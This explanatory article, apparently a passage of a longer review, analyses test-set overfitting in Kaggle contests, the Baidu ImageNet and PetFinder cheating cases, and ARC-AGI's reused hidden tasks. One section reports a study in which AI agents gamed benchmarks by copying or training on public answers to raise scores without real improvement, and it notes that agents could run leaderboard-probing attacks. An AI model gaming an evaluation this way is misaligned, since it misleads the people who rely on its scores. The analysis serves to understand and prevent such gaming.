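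For the 86 contests with other scoring measures, Meta Kaggle did not contain enough detail to calculate error bars, so Roelofs and colleagues could only inspect the graphs. Most looked similar to those for the accuracy contests. In their appendix, they trace many of the exceptions to organisers' mistakes or unusual formats. Entrants in a contest on brain connections received the public and private questions in separate files, so they knew which were which. In a cancer treatment contest, a team found the test data and answers on a public website, and the organisers had to release a second test set.

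### What the reviewers questioned

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and its three reviewers were favourable. One suggested a more precise conclusion, that there was strong evidence of overfitting but that it was mild. This describes the results better than the paper's "little to no signs", given the excess of significant gaps. The same reviewer asked Roelofs and colleagues to examine the effect of test set size and to report whether submissions kept their ranks. The published version covers test set size but not ranks, which Roelofs and colleagues explain can change a great deal by chance even when nobody has overfitted.

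Two reviewers regretted that the study left out regression contests, where entrants predict a number, as in the Heritage Health Prize. Roelofs and colleagues list these contests as future work and say that handling extreme values properly would require individual predictions.

The reviewer also had reservations about the study's exclusion of contests whose data wasn't split at random. In the brain-recording contest, the organisers put different people in the public and private parts. The reviewer thought this was sensible, because a useful system has to work on people it has never seen. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when the two parts are similar but not quite the same. If so, the study is least informative about the contests that most resemble practical use.

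Kaggle normally limits daily submissions and awards prizes on the private score, so entrants had few queries and little reason to chase the public score. Roelofs and colleagues therefore went further than their data support when they wrote that their findings "call into question" whether limiting the reuse of a test makes results more reliable. A fair test would need similar contests without the submission limits and private scoring.

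### A second ImageNet test

Another way to detect overfitting is to build a new test by the same method as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded in a similar period to the photo-sharing site Flickr, the original source. They hired workers through the same online service to check the labels, and chose 10,000 images. They also built a new 2,000-image test for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures.

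Every model scored lower on the new tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. This looks like the damage one would expect from years of tuning on the same images, but there are three possible causes:

original score − new score = adaptive overfitting + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Sampling error is only about one point either way for 10,000 images. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared old and recent models. Adaptive overfitting should have made recent models lose the most on new images, because their developers had seen many more earlier results, but recent models lost less than old ones. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best recent model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the ImageNet models, each extra point on the old test corresponded to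 about 1.1 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7, even though the dataset's small size had probably encouraged more tuning.

The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model moved to third and the fourth-placed model moved to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new test. AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly what they had originally. In principle, overfitting could also have raised every model's original score by the same amount, which a comparison between models would miss, but that is hard to believe of models developed years apart. Kaggle's random splits avoid this difference in difficulty because the public and private questions come from the same pool.

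### Why the damage was small

One explanation is the similarity between models, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measured on 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score was within one point of the truth. In the paper's calculation, which takes similarity into account, they could test about four times as many.

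That calculation covers models chosen in advance. For models chosen after seeing earlier scores, the proof needs an extra assumption about how similar all of an entrant's possible submissions would be, and the paper doesn't check this for real entrants. It does examine an automatic search program that chose new network designs based on earlier CIFAR-10 scores. Twenty randomly selected designs from that search agreed on 97.5% of the images. The explanation is therefore plausible for Kaggle too, where many teams use the same libraries, but none of these studies measured how similar Kaggle submissions are.

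Questions with many possible answers also leak less information per score. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with attacks that started from a model that was already right about 75% of the time. The most effective attack considered only the categories that the model ranked highest for each image, and it gained about three points with 5,000 queries. The coin-tossing attack would gain about ten points with as many queries on 50,000 yes-or-no questions. Feldman and colleagues add that such an attack takes enough skill that a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry it out by accident.

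This can't be the main reason for the Kaggle results. A third of the 120 contests used AUC, which organisers normally choose for yes-or-no outcomes, and most of those contests also showed little sign of overfitting.

A simpler explanation is that entrants don't rely on the public score. They have training data with answers and can test a model on a portion that they left out of training. In cross-validation, they divide the data into, say, five parts and test on each part a model trained on the other four. With 100,000 training examples and an accuracy of 90%, the sampling error of this estimate is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with more than 0.5 on a public test of 3,000 examples. A sensible entrant will trust her own larger test, especially since the prize depends on private scores. Meta Kaggle doesn't record what entrants do on their own computers, so we can't tell how many work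 this way. The explanation also doesn't apply to a company whose model is tested on hidden questions unlike anything in its own data.

### Shake-ups

When Kaggle reveals the private scores, some teams rise or fall by hundreds of places, which entrants call a shake-up. Close scores on a small test set are enough to cause one, though entrants often blame overfitting.

Suppose 1,000 teams enter a contest whose public and private parts are the same size, and no team adapts anything to the public score. Their true success rates follow a bell curve around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so about two thirds lie between 89.7% and 90.3%. On 6% of the questions, exactly one of any two equally good teams is right. The gap between their scores on n questions is due to luck and has a standard deviation of √(0.06/n), or 0.77 points for 1,000 questions. Each team's share of that luck has a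 standard deviation of about 0.55 points, nearly twice that of the true success rates.

| Questions in each part | Public leader's lead over the average team | Same team's expected private lead | Typical private rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | about 230th |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | about 9th |
| 100,000 | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | about 2nd |

With 1,000 questions, the team leading the public leaderboard is there mostly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the private questions. It typically falls more than 200 places, even without overfitting through feedback. A larger private set would measure the teams more accurately, but the public set would also have to be large for its leader to be a good team rather than a lucky one.

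For this reason, Roelofs and colleagues studied scores instead of ranks. They also compared their results with a Kaggle user's analysis of shake-ups, and the two generally agreed on which contests had problems.

Recent contests show how hard it is to tell luck from overfitting. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one entrant's record of his scores. His best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored only 0.844 in public. Another model fell from 0.856 in public to 0.832 in private, which he attributed to overfitting. But on two sets of 500 questions, the standard error of such a gap would be about 2.3 points, almost as large as the 2.4-point fall. Either way, he would have missed his best submission if he had chosen his final entries by public score.

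*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. It describes four prompts that had the top public planning score. Three of them lost 18 points or more on the private test, while the one that relied most on worked examples lost only 9. One lower-scoring entry gained 18. The paper treats these results as a sign that worked examples reduce overfitting. But almost all these figures are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had about 11 tasks. If so, an 18-point drop is a difference of two tasks, and the advantage of worked examples is only one task.

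Shake-ups can also be modest. In the contest that *KohakuRAG* (2026) describes, the winning team led both the public and private rankings. The top public teams generally stayed competitive, though one of the top ten fell 12 places.

### Contests since 2019, and automated entrants

The 2019 results come from a much smaller Kaggle. By July 2026, Meta Kaggle covered 11,930 contests and 18.7 million submissions, according to *Stranded Credentials* (2026). In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) analysed newer data than the 2019 study and, in agreement with it, concluded that entrants' models generalise well on average. However, they wrote their analysis for a hackathon, under time pressure and without peer review.

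Repeated scoring remains a concern. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls it a slow information leak and cites the ARC contests, where organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. That test is a hundredth of the minimum size Roelofs and colleagues suggested, so their reassuring results are weak evidence about it.

The biggest change since 2019 is that AI agents can now build and submit models themselves. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. It awards medals by comparing their scores with the private leaderboards, because its developers found that human submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones. High scores can mislead for other reasons. *AgentGA* (2026) warns that language models may have read winning solutions to old contests during training. *CoMind* (2025) notes that the benchmark's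 test questions may come from Kaggle's published training data, which other publicly available models may also have used.

*KompeteAI* (2025) found that when its developers submitted agents' work to Kaggle itself, medal rates were much lower than on MLE-bench, and no agent won a medal on a set of recent contests. Newer agents may do better. The gap isn't evidence of adaptive overfitting, since contamination or a different test set could also produce it. CoMind's developers entered their agents in eight live contests but gave them no access to the leaderboard while the agents wrote code, so the experiment can't show what an agent would do with a stream of public scores.

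*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a study of 13 AI agents on 34 tasks that found 403 runs where an agent raised its public score by a shortcut that did not improve its score on a hidden test. Stronger models did this more often, and agents under more pressure did it sooner. Explicitly telling agents not to use the public answers mostly stopped it. In most of the 403 runs, the agent copied the public answers or trained on them, which Kaggle entrants can't do because Kaggle keeps the answers behind its public score secret.

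An agent could still carry out the coin-tossing attack, and it could continue past a hundred submissions, when a person might give up. Daily limits would restrain it as they do people. At three submissions a day for 90 days, the attack would add about five points on 10,000 public yes-or-no questions.

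## Baidu on ImageNet and the PetFinder contest: two teams that broke the rules

The Kaggle studies mostly describe entrants who kept to the rules. In 2015 a team from Baidu evaded the submission limit on the ImageNet test server, and in 2019 the winners of PetFinder, a Kaggle contest about pet adoption, used hidden answers they had obtained elsewhere. Baidu's extra submissions probably improved its score very little. The PetFinder team gained about a hundred places by using the answers, which no submission limit could have prevented.

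### The ImageNet test server

The ImageNet challenge was an annual image-recognition contest, but researchers could also use its test server between contests. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset of 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers did not publish. Teams uploaded their predictions, and the server returned an error rate. The official measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the system's five best guesses.

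ImageNet had no private leaderboard of the kind Kaggle uses. Researchers reported the server's scores directly in their papers, so the main protection against overfitting was the limit stated on the submission page: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

In early 2015, Microsoft, Google and Baidu were competing for the ImageNet record. He and colleagues reported Microsoft's result, *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported Google's, and *Deep Image*, by Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015), reported Baidu's second result. The dates come from AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015).

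| Company | Date in 2015 | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Before Microsoft's result | 5.98% |
| Microsoft | 6 February | 4.94% |
| Google | 11 February | 4.82% |
| Baidu | 11 May | 4.58% |

Baidu credited its result to a purpose-built supercomputer, which let it train larger models on higher-resolution images. The press covered the record within days. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Artificial-Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015) now opens with a correction.

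### At least 30 accounts and 200 submissions

On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had evaded the weekly limit by creating several accounts. The organisers wrote that someone had alerted them, but did not say who. In a second announcement on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) named Baidu and said the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, three days after Baidu reported its record.

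The period lasted about 24 weeks, so the rule allowed about 48 submissions. Baidu made at least four times as many.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked Baidu not to submit to the server or the challenge for 12 months. The announcement describes this as a request, although press reports called it a ban. The request covered object detection and localisation as well as classification, because the tasks shared some of their data and the organisers worried about any new entry that built on the earlier results.

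Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake and put the total at about 200 submissions, though VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* quotes the apology as saying "over 200". After an internal inquiry, Baidu said that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit and that it had dismissed him. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* identified him as Ren Wu, the lead author of *Deep Image*.

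Wu denied cheating. He told AIwire that he had understood "you" on the submission page to mean each person, so he reckoned that his paper's five authors could make about 260 submissions. That figure assumes 26 weeks; for the 24 weeks in the organisers' account, it would be about 240, still more than 200. Wu admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten submissions in a week, which broke the rule even on his reading.

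His reading is hard to defend for other reasons too. Even if the limit applied to each person, a team of five would not need 30 accounts. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* adds that a limit per person would reward teams for recruiting extra members, and that no other team seems to have understood the rule this way. It concludes from the organisers' graphs that Baidu made more submissions than all the other teams combined.

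The rule's wording was still careless, and the server did not enforce the limit the organisers intended. With 30 accounts, a team could make 60 submissions a week while each account stayed within its limit. A limit on teams works only if the organiser can tell which accounts belong to the same team, for instance by checking who registers them or looking for bursts of similar entries. The organisers promised to monitor the server more closely. A second, private set of test images would have made the rule less important.

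### How much could the extra submissions have gained?

Baidu led Google by 0.24 percentage points, or 240 images out of 100,000, and Microsoft by 0.36 points. The organisers said extra submissions could have helped the team pick the best of many similar entries by their test scores, or use those scores to decide which methods to develop further.

To estimate the first gain, suppose Baidu had 200 equally good entries, each with a true error rate of 4.6%, and published the one with the best score. One score on 100,000 images has a standard error of √(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000), or 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.75 standard deviations better than the average. If the entries made independent mistakes, the best one's measured error rate would therefore be about 0.18 points lower than its true rate.

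Similar entries share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. If d is the share of images on which exactly one of two entries is right, and n is the number of images, then

gain from picking the best ≈ c × √( d / (2n) )

where c is 2.75 for 200 entries and 2.23 for the 48 that the rule allowed. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column shows what a deliberate attacker could gain by applying the coin-tossing method from the Heritage example to two equally good entries.

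| Images on which exactly one of two entries is right | Best of 48 | Best of 200 | Deliberate attack, 200 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 8.8% (independent mistakes) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Nobody outside Baidu knows the right value of d, but 1% seems reasonable for slight variations on one system. In that case, picking the best of 200 entries would account for about a quarter of the lead over Google. Picking the best of 48, which the rules allowed, would have gained almost as much, since the extra 150 or so submissions added only about 0.01 points.

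Even this figure is probably too high, because the 200 entries were not equally good. Baidu's published error fell from 5.98% to 4.58%, so some entries probably came from earlier, weaker systems. That 1.4-point fall is also much larger than anything in the table, which suggests that most of the improvement was real.

The deliberate attack, by contrast, could have produced the whole lead over Google if d was about 3%. Nothing in the organisers' account suggests that Baidu carried out such an attack, and they describe a team testing many slightly different solutions.

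The second advantage is harder to quantify because it need not involve overfitting. A team that checks every idea against 100,000 extra labelled images will choose between ideas more accurately than one that relies on 50,000 validation images. Its final system may therefore be better, even on fresh images. The score would then measure the system accurately, but it would be unfair to compare it with the scores of rivals who had kept to the limit. Matthew Zeiler, the head of the image-recognition company Clarifai, said in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that the organisers kept the test set on a separate server with limited access to stop teams from tuning their models to it.

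In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that checking test results too often to learn about a model is much less serious than doing so to game the contest. He found Wu's explanation plausible and suggested analysing the record of submissions to test it. This was sensible, since a long run of near-identical entries would look quite different from a series of new designs. He also thought Baidu should publish any further evidence from its inquiry. The organisers wrote that they had to stay neutral and could not work with any team to interpret its results.

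Published scores can't show whether a team gained by picking its best entry. One common check is whether a system does suspiciously better on the test images than on the validation images. Google's system had an error of 4.9% on validation and 4.82% on the test, but chance alone gives such a gap a standard error of about 0.12 points. The 0.06 points that Baidu may have gained would be too small to detect.

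### The PetFinder contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, ran a contest on Kaggle from 28 December 2018 to 28 March 2019. Entrants predicted how quickly a pet would be adopted from its online profile. PetFinder.my planned to turn the winning entries into tools to help shelters improve their pets' profiles. About 2,000 teams competed for prizes totalling 100,000 Malaysian ringgit, according to PetFinder.my (2019). The winning team, BestPetting, received $10,000.

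BestPetting had known some of the answers. The test pets were real animals with public listings, so what had happened to them could be found outside the contest. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team probably collected the data from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, while *The Problem with Accuracy*, a post on the blog of the software company DataRobot, says it came from the PetFinder.my website. The team then hid the answers in its program, among functions with ordinary names.

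To avoid suspicion, the team had its program use the true answer for only about one pet in ten. Without those answers, the entry would have scored about 0.428, where 1 is perfect, and finished around 100th. Correct answers for a tenth of the pets would close roughly a tenth of the gap to 1, raising the score to about 0.48. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912, but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of the method, because a team trying to look realistic would hardly have submitted a score twice as high as the one in 100th place. The 0.912 may be what the program could have scored if it had used more of the answers.

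Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian who was still at school when the contest ended, had finished sixth. He volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning entries on its website, which gave him access to BestPetting's code. Nine months after the contest closed, he worked out what the code was doing. He also calculated what the team would have scored without the stolen answers.

Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one member, Pavel Pleskov, because the evidence pointed to him as the person mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised on the team's behalf and said he intended to return the prize money. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai, which he had joined after the contest. He said he had wanted points towards Kaggle's overall ranking of its users, not the money.

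### Why Kaggle's usual protections did not help

Submission limits and private leaderboards work against entrants who learn from their scores, as Baidu's team did. BestPetting already had the answers, so one submission would have been enough. The private leaderboard offered no protection because the team could look up the pets that counted towards it.

The answers were exposed before the contest began. An organiser can reduce this risk by searching public sources for the answers before choosing the test questions, although PetFinder.my could not realistically have taken its listings offline. It is safer to score entries on events that have not happened yet. PetFinder.my could have closed the contest, waited for new listings, and compared each program's predictions with the adoptions that followed. The results would have taken longer, but nobody could have looked up the answers before submitting.

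BestPetting's score was weak evidence of cheating, since a better model could have earned the same score honestly. The code was stronger evidence because it had to contain the answers. Once Minixhofer had the code, he could trace where its predictions came from and remove the part that used those answers.

Minixhofer only had that chance because he was helping the organiser. Kaggle's rules required winning code to carry an open-source licence but did not require anyone to publish it, and he told Vice that even contest organisers misunderstood this. He thought compulsory publication would prevent similar cases. It would help, because rival teams have the skill and motive to read a winner's code closely, but it would not guarantee discovery, since BestPetting had deliberately made its code look routine.

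Publishing code would have been much less useful against Baidu, because a program chosen for its lucky test score looks like any other program. The evidence against the team was in the server's record of submissions. A similar record would not have exposed BestPetting, which could have won without making extra submissions.

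## ARC-AGI-1: the same 100 hidden tasks from 2019 to 2024

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy but that AI systems mostly failed until 2024. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. He kept some of the puzzles private, and four contests between 2020 and 2024 ranked entrants on the same 100 private puzzles. Entrants uploaded programs without seeing these puzzles, so they couldn't hide the answers in their code as BestPetting did. But they received about 10,000 scores in total, and the organisers eventually decided that so much feedback had put the test at risk.

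### What an ARC task looks like

Each task starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize, which now maintains the test, gives a very small example in *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. Each number stands for a colour, and the slash separates the top row from the bottom row:

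| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Second demonstration | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Third demonstration | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the whole grid with the one colour that isn't 0, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Most tasks are harder. A typical grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide, the largest are 30 by 30, and there are ten colours. A rule might be to extend a line until it hits an obstacle, or to find the shape that appears most often. The solver has to work out the size of the output grid and get every cell right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid.

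He wanted a test that nobody could practise for, so every task has its own rule. He also avoided generating most tasks with a program, because a developer who worked out how the program operated could then solve them all. Writing tasks by hand is slow, and this kept the sets small:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Everyone | Developing a system |
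| Public evaluation | 400 | Everyone | Checking a finished system |
| Private | 100 | The organisers | Ranking contest entries |
| Semi-private, from mid-2024 | 100 | The organisers and the companies whose models they test | Testing commercial models |

Chollet's paper announced 200 private tasks, but the contests used only 100. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), written before the semi-private set existed, therefore counts 900 tasks in total. The semi-private tasks may be the 100 that the contests left out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes them only as "hand selected", and a hand-picked set can easily be harder or easier than the others.

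### Four contests

The first contest ran on Kaggle in 2020 with $20,000 in prizes. Two contests called ARCathon followed in 2022 and 2023, and ARC Prize 2024 offered $1.1 million. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the private tasks was 20% in 2020, about 34% by early 2024 and 55.5% at the end of that year. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, was not eligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. The best eligible team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

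Kaggle normally keeps back part of the hidden answers for the final ranking, but in the 2020 ARC contest all 100 hidden tasks counted towards the live score, as an entrant explains in Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*. He says the organisers were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of them, but the winner solved 21.

Most entrants wrote a collection of small operations, such as cutting out a shape, recolouring it or rotating it. Their programs searched for a combination of operations that reproduced the demonstration pairs. The entrant says people used the live score to decide which operations to keep. If adding a piece of code didn't change the score, they removed it, because programs had limited time to run. He thought this turned the contest into guessing what the hidden tasks were.

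A simplified example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose an entrant tries 50 new operations, one per submission, and each has a one in five chance of solving one extra task in any set of 100. About ten of them raise her score by a point each, so she keeps those, drops the rest and gains about ten points. On 100 fresh tasks, the same ten operations would add only about two points, since each still has a one in five chance of solving an extra task. In practice the drop on fresh tasks would be smaller, because some operations are useful more often than others and she is more likely to keep those.

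ARC Prize's guide now advises developers not to keep modifying a program using its evaluation score on the public tasks as feedback. But for four contests, the live leaderboard let entrants use their scores on the private tasks this way.

Entrants could also carry what they learned in one contest into the next. The guide describes "ensemble" entries, which combine programs published by earlier entrants, and says this approach produced the record at the time. If a program's author had tuned it to the private score, anyone who reused it also inherited the tuning.

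Chollet foresaw part of the problem in 2019, when he warned that the tasks might overlap and be open to shortcuts. He expected contests to expose these weaknesses quickly and planned to keep adding tasks. He and his colleagues began work on a replacement in late 2021, but it did not appear until 2025. The entrant suggested a collection of more than 10,000 tasks written by volunteers, with a new version each year.

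### How much 10,000 scores can reveal

Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on the private tasks. They accept that one score reveals little, but argue that thousands of scores could let entrants infer what the hidden tasks are like and gradually tune their programs to them.

The estimate may be low. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 contest attracted 1,430 teams. The 2025 contest, which used new tasks, attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. If teams submitted about as often in 2024, that year's contest alone produced more than 10,000 scores.

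Information theory gives an upper limit on what the scores could reveal. A whole-number score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most

log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Ten thousand scores therefore carry at most 67,000 bits. Writing out 100 answer grids of 90 cells each, with ten possible colours per cell, takes only about 100 × 90 × log₂(10), or 30,000 bits. In principle, the scores had room for the whole answer key twice over.

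The real figure is far lower, mainly because most scores were predictable. The limit of 6.7 bits applies only if all 101 possible scores are equally likely. An entry whose true success rate on such tasks is 20% will nearly always score between 12 and 28, which reduces the information to about 4 bits. A small revision of an old entry reveals even less. If the score has an 80% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance each of rising or falling by one point, it carries only 0.9 bits. The Weights & Biases entrant's own program solved one hidden task, and scores that low reveal very little.

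Entrants also couldn't work out the answers from random guesses, as the coin-tossing attack does with yes-or-no questions. A 9 by 10 grid with ten colours can take 10⁹⁰ forms, so a random guess will almost certainly score zero and teach the entrant nothing. A score can only confirm answers the program has already found, and because it is a total, it doesn't show which tasks the program solved.

Someone could still learn about the hidden tasks by making her program fail some of them on purpose. If it solves 20 hidden tasks, she can make it fail every task whose output grid is smaller than the largest demonstration output. She can then work out from the drop in her score how many of the 20 have such a grid. This works only for tasks her program can already solve.

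Even so, the number of bits is a poor measure of the damage. In the 50-operation example, each score carries about 0.7 bits, so the entrant receives only 36 bits in total, yet they are enough to give her a false gain of eight points. With only 100 tasks, a little information can inflate a score substantially if someone uses it to decide what to keep.

### The luckiest of 10,000 entries

Scores can mislead even if no entrant reacts to them. Suppose 10,000 entries each truly solve 20% of tasks of this kind, and that they succeed and fail independently of one another. The standard deviation of a score on 100 tasks is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4 points. The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is typically 3.85 standard deviations above the average, so the best entry would show about

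20 + 3.85 × 4 ≈ 35%

The exact calculation gives between 36% and 37%, because scores this far below 50% spread slightly further at the top than they would on a bell curve. On new tasks, the winner's score would fall back to 20%.

Real entries gain much less because they are similar to each other. Teams used many of the same operations, and each team's later entries were mostly revisions of its earlier ones. The effect can be calculated with the formula from the Baidu case, gain ≈ c × √(d/2n). Here c = 3.85 for 10,000 entries, n = 100 tasks, and d is the share of tasks that exactly one of two entries solves.

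| Tasks out of 100 that exactly one of two entries solves | Best of 10,000 entries, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 32 (independent entries) | 15 points higher |
| 8 | 8 points higher |
| 2 | 4 points higher |

The 2020 results suggest that the entries were far from independent. Chollet and colleagues report that researchers later pooled all the submissions and found that together they had solved 49 of the 100 private tasks, although the best single entry had solved about 20. If entries were independent, three that each solved 20% of the tasks would be expected to solve 49% between them, since 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Thirteen that each solved only 5% would also be enough. A Kaggle contest normally has hundreds of teams, so the teams must mostly have been solving the same tasks.

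Chollet and colleagues were more concerned about how the teams had solved those tasks. The successful entries mainly used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of operations. The researchers concluded that nearly half the private tasks might be solvable by computing power alone, without the kind of reasoning that ARC was supposed to measure. This seems a fair inference, because a program is unlikely to produce an exact grid by accident. However, a single program that merged all the entries would not necessarily have scored 49%, because it would produce many different answers to each task and have to choose three without knowing which was right.

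The pooled figure later rose further. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private tasks. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the test was approaching saturation.

### What happened on other hidden tasks

The best check for overfitting to the private tasks is to run the same systems on hidden tasks for which nobody has received scores. The semi-private set made this possible. The 2020 winner, who competed as icecuber, scored 20% on the private tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. The ARChitects scored 53.5% and 56%, respectively.

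Neither change is large enough to mean much. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points for the 2020 winner and 7 points for the ARChitects. Stricter rules may also account for some of the older program's loss, since Chollet had allowed three attempts per task and Vahdati and colleagues describe two. The sets are too small to rule out a true loss of ten points. But if feedback had produced most of the progress since 2020, the ARChitects should have done much worse on the new tasks.

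When ARC Prize opened a leaderboard for commercial models in 2024, it compared their scores on the public evaluation tasks with their scores on the semi-private tasks. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports the results for five systems. The last two rows of the table come from ARC Prize's test of a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024.

| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Change in points |
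|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | 39% | 17% | −22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | −3.5 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| o3 preview, less computing power | 82.8% | 75.7% | −7.1 |
| o3 preview, more computing power | 91.5% | 87.5% | −4 |

Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built his system on GPT-4o. The system had the model write 2,048 short programs for each task, as ARC Prize describes, and then chose the most promising ones.

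The 22-point fall can't have come from overfitting to scores on the private tasks, because neither set in this comparison contains those tasks. ARC Prize offered four possible explanations: small samples, contamination, solutions that overfitted the public examples, and public tasks that were easier.

Small samples can't explain the gap between the 2020 winner's public and hidden scores, which is nearly five times its standard error of about 4.5 points. Contamination is a real concern for the language models, since the public answers are on the code-sharing site GitHub, which many developers use for training data. But the 2020 winner used a search program, not a language model trained on web text. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the public examples and a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

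If the public tasks were easier, every system should have done better on them. Most did, and the language models did so by similar amounts after adjusting for each model's ability. One way to adjust is to compare odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. For Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and both versions of o3, the odds of solving a public task were between 1.5 and 1.9 times the odds of solving a semi-private one. If that advantage was due entirely to easier tasks, someone who scored 17% on the semi-private set would be expected to score between 24% and 28% on the public set.

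The 2020 winner scored 39%. By this rough estimate, easier tasks account for between a third and a half of the 22-point gap. The rest probably comes from overfitting to the public examples, which the winner could study, along with their answers, while deciding which operations to write. The estimate is uncertain because each language model's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, and any contamination would make the public tasks look easier than they were.

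Greenblatt's result is harder to explain. If the public tasks had been as much easier for his system as for the plain language models, it should have scored at least 53% on them instead of 42%. His score on the semi-private set has a standard error of 5 points, so he may have been lucky there. The sets may also contain different kinds of puzzle, and the public set may suit a search through simple grid operations better than it suits programs written by a language model. In that case, which set is harder would depend on the system.

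### Separate sets for intermediate and final scores

The organisers could not show how much harm the 10,000 scores had done, but they changed the design anyway. This was reasonable, since the change took little effort and 100 tasks were too few to settle the question. The next version, ARC-AGI-2, has two hidden sets of 120 new tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that entrants see their scores on the semi-private set during a contest, while the private set determines the final result. Most Kaggle contests already had this division into public and private leaderboards in 2020.

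Chollet and colleagues also dealt with the sets' unequal difficulty. They tested candidate tasks on about 400 volunteers, then divided the tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets. Sets that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI systems, but matching them this way removes one likely cause of the earlier gap.

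The arrangement was still in place in 2026. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a system that ran on all 240 hidden tasks in a single run, but only the semi-private score was available at the time of writing.

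## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: hidden tasks sent to AI companies' servers

ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 to give contest entrants live scores, and it sends the same tasks to companies such as OpenAI and Google when it tests commercial models. The tasks can therefore become less useful as a test through score feedback, as the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 may have done, and through exposure on servers that ARC Prize doesn't control.

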